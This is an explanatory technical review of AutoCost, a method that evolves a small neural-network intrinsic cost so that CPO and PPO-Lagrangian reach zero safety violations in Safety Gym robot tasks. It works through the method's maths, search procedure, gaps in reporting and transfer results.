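# AutoCost: evolving intrinsic cost functions for zero-violation constrained reinforcement learning

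## Why constrained learners miss zero violations

AutoCost is a method for training simulated robots by trial and error so that the behaviour they learn breaks no safety rules. Tairan He, Weiye Zhao and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2023. It uses evolutionary search to find an extra cost signal, which a standard learning algorithm then receives in addition to the environment's own penalties.

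AutoCost is a method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it senses into what it does) to collect more reward. Safety is hard to build into that one number, because a designer who subtracts a fixed penalty for danger has to guess its size before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Their paper introduced Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that AutoCost uses. They argue for constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a reward for the task and a separate cost for danger, and must maximise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

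*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that, with the cost ceiling set to zero, two standard algorithms still run robots into hazards after training has converged. It attributes this mainly to the cost signal. To see how much of that explanation holds, we need to write out the problem.

### The constrained problem and two ways to solve it

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, that gives later steps less weight. A policy $\pi$ then has two scores, each an average over the episodes it produces:

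$$R^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

The first is the reward return and the second is the cost return. The learner must maximise $R^\pi$ subject to $J_c^\pi \le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. Ray et al. set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for every step that contains an unsafe interaction, so a policy passes if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. He et al. want $d = 0$. They call the environment's own cost the extrinsic cost, and they use it to measure violations even when the learner receives other signals.

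PPO-Lagrangian, the simpler of their two learners, turns the constraint into a price. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. The Lagrangian part replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; R^\pi - \lambda\,(J_c^\pi - d)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate between cost and reward. The learner alternates: it improves the policy at the current price, then it adjusts the price. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard adjustment as

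$$\lambda \leftarrow \big(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c^\pi - d)\big)_+$$

with $\alpha$ a learning rate and the plus sign meaning that anything below zero becomes zero. Cost above the limit raises the price and cost below the limit lowers it. The price always lags behind the behaviour, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

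The other learner is CPO, Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name. CPO carries no price over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best new policy within a small neighbourhood of the current policy $\pi_k$, the trust region, among those it expects to respect the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c^{\pi_k} + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

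Here the advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy's average from the same state, and $D$ measures how far the policy has moved. In practice, CPO solves a simplified version that uses linear estimates of reward and cost. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering cost.

CPO's guarantee allows cost to exceed the limit $d$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost return after an update is at most $d + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Real updates do far better than this worst case, but the bound gives little assurance when the limit is zero. Ray and colleagues found that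 CPO exceeded its limit on virtually all of Safety Gym's constrained tasks even at $d = 25$, and attributed this to approximation errors. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, CPO's average violation was 0.593 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.026.

### What a limit of zero asks for

If a cost can never be negative, its average total can be zero only if unsafe steps have zero probability. A limit of zero "in expectation" therefore amounts to state-wise safety, the requirement that a safety condition hold at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the same group, define that requirement as a ceiling on the cost of each transition. They separate methods that meet it throughout training from methods that aim to meet it only after convergence, and AutoCost is one of the latter. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a later paper on hard constraints,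 argues for a limit of zero because any positive limit builds an arbitrary amount of acceptable risk into the problem and ends up as a tuning parameter.

Zero violations is the right target in many applications, but it is an odd one for a Lagrangian learner. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, falls only when measured cost is below the limit. Measured cost cannot be negative, so when the limit is zero the multiplier can never fall.

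If the multiplier starts at 1, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.05, and four successive batches of experience have average costs of 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, then with a cost limit of 0.5 the multiplier goes to 1.000, 0.985, 0.960 and 0.940. With a limit of 0, the same batches take it to 1.025, 1.035, 1.035 and 1.040. The multiplier can no longer fall, so it can't correct a starting value that was too high, as it normally would. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the software library's documentation, a large starting multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with low reward, while smaller values risk violations.

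The Lagrange multiplier can only increase, but it grows too slowly to bring violations to zero, because its updates shrink as violations do. At an average cost of 0.01, each update adds 0.0005 to the multiplier. A run of ten million steps in batches of 30,000 has only about 333 updates, so the multiplier would rise by about 0.17 over the whole run.

Violations also become harder to eliminate as they become rarer. At Safety Gym's standard episode length, a batch of 30,000 steps holds 30 episodes. Suppose the policy runs into a hazard in one episode out of a hundred. The chance that a batch contains no violation is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 per cent. About three in four updates then have no unsafe steps in their new data, which therefore only push the policy towards higher reward, often through riskier shortcuts. For the same reason, thirty evaluation episodes without a violation are weak evidence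 that the true rate is zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias In Constrained Reinforcement Learning For Safe Exploration* instead attributes the problem to learned estimates of future cost that are too low.

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The condition ensures that a bounded multiplier solves the problem. With a non-negative cost and $d = 0$, no policy has room to spare, so the condition fails. Such a multiplier might still suffice in a given task, but it is no longer guaranteed.

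### Asking for less than zero

He and colleagues based their own diagnosis on experiments. With a limit of 0.5, both learners brought the average extrinsic cost per episode down to about 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither reached 0, even after convergence. He and colleagues say the learners oscillate around the limit instead of strictly meeting it. This explains part of the failure, because a cost that fluctuates near zero and cannot go below it has an average above zero.

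An obvious remedy is to set a negative cost limit. No policy can meet such a limit when costs are non-negative, but it might still push the fluctuations down. AutoCost tested limits of −0.1 and −1.0. CPO came near zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, with a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of 0.

CPO's result follows from its recovery step. With $d = -1$, a policy with no violations still counts as 1 over the limit. The update searches for a nearby policy that lowers the cost by 1, usually finds none, and falls back on lowering cost alone, so reward hardly affects learning from then on. He et al. give essentially the same explanation, that the negative limit makes CPO update in the most conservative way, based only on the constraint.

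AutoCost is less convincing on PPO-Lagrangian. It says that a negative limit applies "relatively same penalty" at each policy update. This is correct for any single update, since $d$ is a constant and does not affect which direction improves the policy for a given Lagrange multiplier. Over a whole run, however, the standard rule makes the penalty grow. With $d = -1$, the multiplier rises by at least $\alpha$ at every update, however safe the robot has become, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ that adds more than 16 over 333 updates. A multiplier that large should make the robot cautious. The robot did not become cautious, which suggests that the multiplier's learning rate was small or that the implementation departs from the textbook rule. The null result may be due as much to one of these as to Lagrangian methods in general.

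### Three costs built from distance

Their other hypothesis concerned the cost function. Like a reward given only on success, a cost given only on violation provides no feedback on most of what the agent does. Reward designers often fix this by rewarding progress, so He and colleagues tried a cost for approaching hazards or obstacles. Here $\mathrm{dist}_t$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard or obstacle at step $t$. They test one such cost in the main text and add two more in the appendix of the preprint, *AutoCost* (2023).

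The difference between them is easiest to see on two invented paths past a hazard of radius 0.3. One robot drives through the hazard, at successive distances of 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 from its centre. Another goes around it, at distances of 1.0, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0.

| Cost | Formula per step | Total, driving through | Total, going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive approach distance | $\max(\mathrm{dist}_{t-1} - \mathrm{dist}_t,\, 0)$ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
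| Signed distance change | $\mathrm{dist}_{t-1} - \mathrm{dist}_t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Indicator of approach | 1 if $\mathrm{dist}_t < \mathrm{dist}_{t-1}$, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2 |

The positive approach distance did best, but its results depended on the learner. CPO converged quickly to a policy with no violations and earned poor reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended near zero violations with satisfactory reward. He et al. attribute the difference to "different algorithmic designs" without elaborating, but the two updates suggest an explanation. Going around the hazard is safe but still incurs a cost of 0.4. Under a limit of zero, the only policies that qualify are those that never move closer to the nearest hazard, which rules out most useful trips across a cluttered floor. CPO tries to enforce that limit, so it ends up in recovery mode again. PPO-Lagrangian can keep learning without satisfying the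 limit. It receives a penalty for approaching the hazard, and because the path through the hazard has a higher cost than the path around it, the penalty steers the policy around.

The signed version fails because, as the table shows, it adds cost as the robot approaches a hazard and subtracts the same amount as the robot leaves, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. Achiam and colleagues prove a closely related result in their appendix: adding a term of the form $\gamma f(s') - f(s)$, where $s'$ is the state after $s$, shifts the return of every policy by the same constant. With $\gamma$ near 1, the signed change is almost such a term, so it barely distinguishes a safe policy from an unsafe one. The signed change can also be negative, so a zero limit no longer ensures state-wise safety. A robot can run through a hazard and then cancel the added cost by driving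 away.

The indicator of approach is never negative and preserves that link, but the link is useless because the total is zero only if the robot never approaches a hazard. The indicator also ignores how far the robot moved and how near the hazard was. A small drift toward a hazard from the far side of the arena gets the same cost as the last step over its edge, and both robots in the table have a total cost of 2.

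He and colleagues judged none of their hand-designed costs "good enough to achieve both zero violation and satisfying reward performance", and gave this as their reason for automating the design. The evidence for that step is weak. All three costs are variations on one idea, the change in distance, and none accounts for how close the robot is. PPO-Lagrangian also came close to achieving both goals with the first cost. The experiments do show that the same cost can work well for one learner and very badly for another, which makes it harder to design a single function for both.

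### The cost that the robots actually paid

The main text of *AutoCost* describes the usual costs in this field as indicators, positive in an unsafe state and zero in a safe one, and blames their sparsity. Safety Gym's benchmark tasks do use indicators in the strict sense, 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, although Ray and colleagues made the cost configurable. The appendix of *AutoCost* has something different for hazards, which in Safety Gym are circles on the floor that a robot can enter without bumping into anything:

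$$c = \max(0,\; \text{hazard radius} - \text{distance to the hazard's centre})$$

The hazard cost is zero up to the edge of the circle and rises inside it to a maximum at the centre. The robot that drove through the hazard in the example would incur a cost of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for its one step inside. Pillars, the other type of constraint in the experiments, are rigid obstacles, and the robot incurs a cost when it hits them.

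Part of the argument still holds if "indicator" loosely means any cost that is positive only in unsafe states. The complaint about sparsity is then that the cost gives no signal outside the circle, which is as true of the graded cost as of a strict indicator. Zero cost also means the same thing under both, so the main measure, zero violations, is sound.

Inside the circle, the robot does get information about which way is out, so the learners in these experiments had more information than the word "indicator" suggests. An average cost of 0.5 per episode would mean one unsafe step every two episodes under a strict indicator, but under the graded cost it could mean ten steps per episode at a depth of 0.05. A limit of 0.5 here therefore cannot be compared with the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used.

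The graded cost may even make the last violations harder to eliminate, because the shallowest ones incur almost no cost. Suppose that clipping a hazard to depth $x$ shortens the route by an amount proportional to $x$. For a shallow cut, the time spent inside the hazard grows roughly as $\sqrt{x}$, so a strict indicator gives a cost of about $\sqrt{x}$, while the graded cost, which multiplies time by depth, is about $x^{1.5}$. Ignoring constants, at $x = 0.01$ the gain is 0.01, the indicator cost is 0.1 and the graded cost is 0.001. A multiplier of 1 deters this cut under the indicator, but the graded cost needs a multiplier of 10, and at a depth of 0.0001 it needs 100. For any finite multiplier, some cut is shallow enough to be worth making, which is a concrete example of the missing finite multiplier from the discussion of Slater's condition. This is only a sketch, since real robots move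 in discrete steps and with some noise. The main text doesn't compare a strict indicator with the graded cost, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from sparsity and how much from a cost that shrinks to zero at the boundary.

Either way, the remedy would be a cost that begins before the agent reaches an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues included one in the original CPO. They added a non-negative term to the environment's cost. This term was the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a model learned alongside the policy. It was meant to add a margin of safety and to smooth out sparse constraints. In their tests, it made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. Ray and colleagues left the term out when they brought CPO to Safety Gym, and the CPO baseline that He and colleagues found inadequate used only the extrinsic cost.

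## Running the search for a cost function

AutoCost uses a small neural network to compute its extra cost, which He and colleagues call the intrinsic cost, and searches for network weights that lead both learners to zero violations. Achiam and colleagues instead chose the form of their extra cost by hand.

### A problem with two levels

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the network, $c^{in}_\theta$ for the intrinsic cost it produces and $c^{ex}$ for the extrinsic cost. During training, the learner receives their sum, the combined cost. In *AutoCost*, the search is one optimisation problem inside another:

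$$\min_\theta\; J^{\pi^*}_{c^{ex}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \big\{\, R^\pi \;:\; J^{\pi}_{c^{ex}+c^{in}_\theta} \le d \,\big\}$$

The inner problem is ordinary constrained training, with the combined cost in place of the extrinsic cost. The outer problem is to compare settings of $\theta$ by the extrinsic cost of the policies they produce.

If the outer problem also used the combined cost, each candidate would be scored on a different scale. Suppose one network adds an intrinsic cost of 0.001 per step and leaves the robot with an extrinsic cost of 0.5 per episode, while another adds 0.02 per step and reduces the extrinsic cost to 0. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, their combined costs are 1.5 and 20, so the search would keep the first network, which is unsafe. The easiest way to get a low score would be to add almost no intrinsic cost, which would leave the learners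 about where they started.

The search is needed because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not solve the constrained problem exactly. With a limit of zero, an exact solver would find a policy without violations from the extrinsic cost alone, if one exists. The search therefore optimises how these two programs behave with their particular settings and length of training, and a network that suits them may not suit another learner.

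A change in $\theta$ affects violations only through a whole training run, so it is impractical to calculate how a small change in one weight would alter the outcome. An evolutionary search avoids this calculation because it uses only a final score for each candidate.

The idea came from reward design. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which evolution set the parameters of an intrinsic reward that controlled how much robots called Cyber Rodents explored. A closer precursor is AutoRL, which *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied to simulated walking robots. The usual reward for these robots is a weighted sum of up to four terms, such as forward speed and a penalty for using the motors. AutoRL searched for the weights, trained a robot on each setting, and judged the result by a simple measure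 such as distance travelled. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, robots trained on AutoRL's rewards with one of the two learning algorithms did 489 per cent better than robots for which the same kind of search had tuned only the learning settings.

AutoCost keeps this split between what the robot trains on and what the designer measures, and applies it to costs. He and colleagues describe it as the first automated search for a cost function aimed at zero violations. AutoRL picked each new candidate using a statistical model fitted to the results so far, which is practical with four weights but harder with the 41 in AutoCost. AutoCost generates new candidates by random mutation instead.

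### The procedure

The search takes place in a single environment, Goal-Hazard-Point, where a simple robot has to reach a goal area on a floor with hazard circles. The robot has one actuator for turning and another for driving.

1. Create 50 candidates by choosing the weights of 50 networks at random.
2. Train CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the combined cost of each candidate, with a cost limit of zero.
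3. Measure the average extrinsic cost per episode of the two converged policies. The mean of the two is the candidate's score.
4. Keep the best 10 per cent, which is five candidates. These are the five with the lowest scores, unless more than five have reached zero violations. In that case, keep the five with the highest reward.
5. Mutate the five survivors to make 50 new candidates. One kind of mutation adds random noise, $\theta' = \theta + z$ with $z \sim N(0, I)$. The other rescales the weights, $\theta' = \theta z$ with $z$ drawn uniformly from a range $[\alpha, \beta]$.
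6. Go back to step 2. The chart of the search in *AutoCost* covers seven stages.

Training two learners per candidate doubles the computation, but it addresses a problem seen with the hand-designed costs, one of which worked well for PPO-Lagrangian and badly for CPO. Since extrinsic cost can't be negative, the mean is zero only if both learners reach zero. Above zero, the mean doesn't show how the cost is split between the learners, so a candidate with costs of 0 and 0.4 ranks the same as one with 0.2 and 0.2.

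A shared cost function may also be a compromise between learners. Faust and colleagues ran a separate search for each learner and reported the weights. For the humanoid judged on distance, the weight on forward speed was 0.91 with one learner and 0.19 with the other. Some of that gap could be noise, or many settings could work about equally well, but it gives little reason to expect the same signal to work best for two learners.

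The rule in step 4 puts safety strictly before reward. This is reasonable because it avoids having to decide how much reward a violation is worth. But reward has no influence until more than five candidates reach zero violations, and until then an intrinsic cost that makes the robot too cautious to move gets a perfect score. This kind of problem is well known in automated reward design. The overview *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended, among the risks of having language models write rewards. AutoCost's later switch to reward should remove the overcautious candidates, although by then all the survivors may descend from a few of them.

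### What the network receives

The network's only inputs are eight readings from a simulated lidar. The lidar divides the robot's surroundings into eight sectors and gives a higher reading for a sector when the nearest hazard in it is closer. The inputs feed four hidden neurons, which feed one output. With one weight per connection and one bias per neuron, the network has 8 × 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 41 parameters. The output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the intrinsic cost is always positive.

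AutoCost leaves out the other sensors to make the search space smaller. This also means the cost cannot depend on where the goal is, so the same network can compute costs for a robot with a different task. However, the network does not take speed as an input, so a robot parked just outside a hazard gets the same cost as one driving straight into it from the same position and heading. No setting of the 41 weights can distinguish these two situations, which a good driver would treat very differently.

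The network also works only with a lidar of eight readings. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, uses 16 readings for hazards in its Goal task. A network for that sensor would have 73 parameters, so anyone using the cost function there would have to merge the readings in pairs or search again.

Forty-one weights are few for a neural network but many for a random search. The noise in step 5 has a typical length of $\sqrt{41}$, or about 6.4. If the starting weights came from the same distribution, a new candidate would be about 6.4 away from its parent, while two unrelated candidates would be about 9.1 apart. With mutations this large, a good candidate may have many poor offspring. The noise also accumulates, and six rounds without selection or rescaling would make the weights about 2.6 times as large as at the start, which tends to turn a smooth cost into something closer to an on-off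 switch. Rescaling could counteract this growth or add to it, depending on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The 41 weights are also hard to interpret, although people can interpret a picture of the resulting cost. More recent searches often evolve something that people can read. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses language models to generate reward functions and human feedback to guide their evolution.

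### Ranking on noisy runs

The ranking is probably the weakest part of the procedure. Each learner trains only once per candidate, and two runs of the same learner on the same problem can produce quite different results. If a mediocre candidate has a 30 per cent chance of zero measured violations in each run, it has a 9 per cent chance of zero in both. A population of 50 such candidates would contain four or five with a perfect score by luck alone, about as many as the search keeps.

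Switching to reward can make this worse. Among candidates with zero measured violations, the rule favours those whose robots earn the most reward, and a robot can often earn more by passing closer to hazards. Those candidates are the most likely to show a violation in another run.

Tairan He had faced the same difficulty in an earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022). That project searched for an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that helps a network form a useful summary of its inputs. The loop was almost the same, with 100 candidates per stage and the top quarter surviving. It also trained each candidate only once, and He and his co-authors acknowledged that this left the robustness of the best ones in doubt. They therefore retrained the top five from one stage in all three of their training environments before choosing a winner. They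 also averaged each candidate's score over five points in training, which smooths out some of the noise. AutoCost scores only the converged policy, which fits its definition of zero violation but loses the smoothing.

*AutoCost* reports no such round of retraining before the final choice. Its later tests of the chosen cost function used five random seeds, which gave that function fresh runs in the environment where the search found it. Those runs can reveal whether it scored well by luck, but they can't recover a better candidate that the search discarded after one unlucky run.

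### From 50 random networks to IC4SRL

None of the 50 random candidates in stage 1 reached zero violations. As the search went on, the population's average extrinsic cost fell. The best candidates improved most clearly, and more and more of them reached zero. He et al. take the downward trend as evidence that the evolutionary search works.

The trend is good evidence that useful properties pass from parent to offspring, because fresh random candidates at every stage would show no trend. It is weaker evidence that evolution was necessary. None of the 50 random networks succeeded, but that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, another 300 random networks, as many as the six later stages contained, would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. A plain random search would have taken the same compute and shown whether evolution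 was necessary, but the main text does not include that comparison.

He and colleagues then chose the candidate with the highest reward from all those that had reached zero violations at any point in the search. They named it IC4SRL, short for "intrinsic cost for safe RL". Selecting for the highest reward probably made the reward measured during the search a little optimistic, just as selecting for zero violations made the violation counts optimistic.

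The search took little compute by the standards of the field. It ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and two GPUs, handled 25 candidates at a time, and took 54.1 hours in total, or about 3.8 hours per batch. AutoCost does not give a total number of training runs, but seven stages of 50 candidates with two learners each come to about 700. That count fits the reported times, since 14 batches, two per stage, would take 53.2 hours at 3.8 hours each. If the 3.8 hours had covered only one of the learners, the total would have been about twice as long.

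The search took 54.1 hours on two GPUs, or about 108 GPU hours. The search for auxiliary losses had a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each of its three environments. Much of that difference must come from the inputs, since the robots in the auxiliary-loss search learned from camera images.

A round of retraining like the one in He's earlier project would have been practical. Retraining five finalists with two learners and ten seeds each would take 100 runs in two batches, or about 7.6 hours. Anyone who repeats the search should probably add this step before anything else.

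Most of the computation goes into training every candidate from scratch. *EvoRS* (2026) avoids this by changing the reward while a single policy trains. After every fixed number of policy updates, it reviews how the current reward has behaved on the policy's recent output and, if needed, compares alternatives before continuing. This saves a great deal of training, but its reward changes along with one policy, whereas AutoCost produces a fixed function that other robots can use.

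### What someone repeating the search would lack

*AutoCost* does not print IC4SRL's 41 weights, so nobody can use it directly from the paper. The weights would fit in a small table. Faust and colleagues printed theirs, and the auxiliary-loss paper gives its winning loss as a one-line formula.

The paper also omits the range $[\alpha, \beta]$ for the rescaling mutation. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 would produce near copies of the parents, while a range that included negative numbers could turn a cost for being near hazards into a cost for being far from them. The notation does not specify whether $z$ is one number for the whole network or a separate number for each weight. The main text's description of the search also omits the share of offspring produced by each kind of mutation.

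The preprint's appendix gives the number of hidden neurons as four in one place and five in another. The correct number is four, because five would give 51 parameters instead of 41. The version of *AutoCost* in the AAAI proceedings has no appendices. Its readers can work out from the count of 41 that the network has eight inputs, but they can't learn about the sigmoid, because the sentence that mentions it is also missing.

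Code would fill all these gaps, but He and colleagues appear never to have released any. Neither version of the paper links to it. In January 2026, He's homepage linked to code for the auxiliary-loss search and for many of his robotics papers, but not for AutoCost. Someone with a similar machine could still run the same kind of search in two or three days, but it would almost certainly end with a different cost function. It would therefore test the method without checking the results reported for IC4SRL.

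## Testing the result: violations, reward and transfer

He and colleagues froze the weights of IC4SRL and trained new robots with it in Goal-Hazard-Point, the environment they had used for the search, and in five others.

Each environment combines a task, an obstacle and a robot. In Goal, the robot moves to a goal area, and a new goal appears elsewhere each time it arrives. In Push, it pushes a box into the goal area. The obstacles are either hazards or pillars. Point is the simple robot used in the search. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. He and colleagues tested six of the twelve possible combinations.

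AutoCost trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with and without IC4SRL in every environment, always with a cost limit of zero. It also trained plain PPO, which ignores cost, to show how dangerously a robot behaves when it pursues only reward. Every combination had five random seeds, and training lasted just under 10 million steps. Safety Gym changes the layout at the start of each episode, so a robot can't reach zero cost by memorising one safe route. The simulator also rejects any layout in which the robot would start with a cost.

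All runs used the same network architecture and the same hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training. The transfer results are more convincing because nobody adjusted anything for the new environments. The comparison with the unaided learners is less even, because the search used about 700 training runs to find a cost function that suits these settings. The unaided learners had no comparable search, for instance over the learning rate of the Lagrange multiplier.

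### Eleven successes out of twelve

With IC4SRL, zero violations were reached in eleven of the twelve pairings of learner and environment. The last two columns of the table give the approximate upper limits of the charts' scales. The scales cover all the learners, including plain PPO, so these limits indicate the general size of the values, not any one learner's result.

| Environment | Change from the search | CPO with IC4SRL | PPO-Lagrangian with IC4SRL | Reward scale up to | Cost scale up to |
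|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Hazard-Point | None | Zero | Zero | ≈ 25 | ≈ 6 |
| Goal-Pillar-Point | Obstacle | Zero | Zero | ≈ 25 | ≈ 6 |
| Push-Hazard-Point | Task | Zero | Zero | ≈ 6 | ≈ 5 |
| Push-Pillar-Point | Task and obstacle | Zero | Zero | ≈ 6 | ≈ 6 |
| Goal-Hazard-Car | Robot | Zero | Zero | ≈ 25 | ≈ 10 |
| Goal-Hazard-Doggo | Robot | Above zero, no meaningful reward | Zero | ≈ 6 | ≈ 4 |

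Without IC4SRL, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations in any of the four Point environments. For the Car environments, He et al. comment only on the runs with IC4SRL.

Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for each step inside a hazard. The appendix of *AutoCost* instead gives the graded cost, which is at most 0.3 per step with the default hazard radius of 0.3. An episode with a cost of 6 would include six steps inside hazards under the default cost and at least 20 under the graded one. Touching a pillar adds a cost of 1 per step, so a cost of 6 from pillars means six steps of contact. The default reward is 1 point for reaching a goal and 1 point for each unit of distance gained on it, so a reward of 25 is very roughly ten goals per episode.

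The exception is Doggo, on which PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with IC4SRL but CPO did not. CPO also earned no meaningful reward there, with or without the intrinsic cost. A Doggo that has learned nothing useful can still run into hazards, because Ray and colleagues designed the robot so that random actions keep it upright and carry it some distance.

He and colleagues reasonably conclude that IC4SRL can help only where the underlying learner already works. But it would be wrong to treat the failure on Doggo as a fixed property of CPO.

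Training time probably matters too. Ray and colleagues trained Doggo for 100 million steps, more than ten times as long as in the AutoCost test, and the reward scale for their similar DoggoGoal1 task goes up to about 50. No learner in the AutoCost test, including plain PPO, earned much more than 6, which is perhaps two or three goals per episode.

The zero limit may also have hindered CPO. A robot that is still learning to walk will often stumble into hazards, and when CPO can't meet its limit, it makes updates that lower cost and ignore reward. Ray and colleagues found that CPO earned 55 per cent of plain PPO's reward across six Doggo environments with a limit of 25, although it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) also used positive limits, and in its experiments model-free learners such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian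 learned a Doggo task within 5 million steps.

PPO-Lagrangian's zero violations on Doggo are also less impressive than they look. Every episode starts in a safe position, so a robot that stands still has no violations. In Ray and colleagues' Doggo tests, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no excess cost and earned essentially no reward. Its rewards were also low in the AutoCost test, so its Doggo may have learned little more than to avoid violations.

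### The price in reward

In the abstract of *AutoCost*, He and colleagues claim zero violations "in all environments" and "comparable performance" with the baselines. The claim of zero violations holds only if one successful learner per environment is enough, because CPO failed on Doggo. "Comparable performance" is hard to reconcile with the main text, where they write that IC4SRL lowers the reward of both learners. They describe this as a trade-off, in which robots behave more conservatively to avoid any violation. They plot the reduction in reward but give no table of final values to quantify "comparable".

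Some loss of reward is to be expected, because the baselines earned part of theirs by cutting through hazards. Ray and colleagues recommend ranking every agent that meets its constraint above every agent that does not, regardless of reward. By that rule, IC4SRL beats the unaided learner wherever it reaches zero violations and the unaided learner doesn't. A robot that never moved would also beat the unaided learner in those cases, so the more useful comparison is with other policies that have no violations, such as those trained with a wide hand-set safety margin.

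The baselines also earn little reward. With a limit of 25, Ray and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian earned about 35 per cent of plain PPO's reward in the Point environments and 37 per cent in the Car environments. A limit of zero is stricter, so a robot with IC4SRL could match PPO-Lagrangian's reward fairly closely and still earn only a small part of what an unconstrained robot earns.

The Push results are the hardest to interpret. Their reward scales end at about 6, and the scale for Push-Hazard-Point extends down to about −4, so at least one learner did worse than doing nothing at some point in training. Push rewards the robot for approaching the box and for moving the box towards the goal, so a negative total usually means that the robot moved away from the box or the box moved away from the goal. Zero violations in Push show that IC4SRL keeps the robot away from obstacles there, but they are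 weak evidence that the robot can move the box to the goal safely.

### Which changes the cost function survives

Transfer here means keeping the cost function fixed while training a new policy from scratch. The experiments did not test moving a trained robot between environments, a separate problem that Ray and colleagues proposed for study.

In tests with the Point robot, both learners still reached zero violations with the cost function when Push replaced Goal as the task, when pillars replaced hazards as the obstacle, and when both changed at once. The cost function also worked with both learners on the Car robot and with one of the two on Doggo, but only in the original task with the original obstacle.

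He and colleagues did not test the evolved cost function with a new learning algorithm or in another simulator. The search used both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so their success in new environments doesn't show whether the function would work with a third algorithm. Within Safety Gym, the tests did not include vases, which are fragile objects, or gremlins, which are moving obstacles. Gremlins would be a hard case, because a network that receives only current distances can't distinguish an approaching obstacle from a retreating one.

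The successes are plausible because the network receives only the eight lidar readings for the obstacles. A hazard at a given distance and angle produces the same readings, and so the same intrinsic cost, whether the robot is driving to a goal or pushing a box. Ray and colleagues predicted something similar in 2019, arguing that a learned constraint should transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

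Pillars are a modest change for a similar reason. Safety Gym's lidar normally measures the distance to an object's centre, and default pillars have a radius of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for hazards. A robot touches a pillar with its edge but enters a hazard with its centre, so the two danger zones are closer in size than the radii are. With a new robot, the hazards stay the same size, and what changes is mainly how quickly the robot can stop or turn. IC4SRL ignores speed, so the same added cost has to leave every robot enough room to do so, as it did for Car.

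He and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The search used only two learners, so another learner might need a more conservative cost to reach zero violations. IC4SRL also depends on the properties and features of Safety Gym.

Changing one line in a configuration file could be enough to break the transfer, because Safety Gym can convert distance into a lidar reading in two ways. With the default exponential setting, an object at distance $x$ gives a reading of $e^{-x}$, so an object 1.0 away gives 0.37. With a linear setting that has a range of 3, the same object gives 0.67, which on the exponential scale corresponds to a distance of 0.4. A cost function evolved on exponential readings would treat the object as closer than it is, and the robot might stay still.

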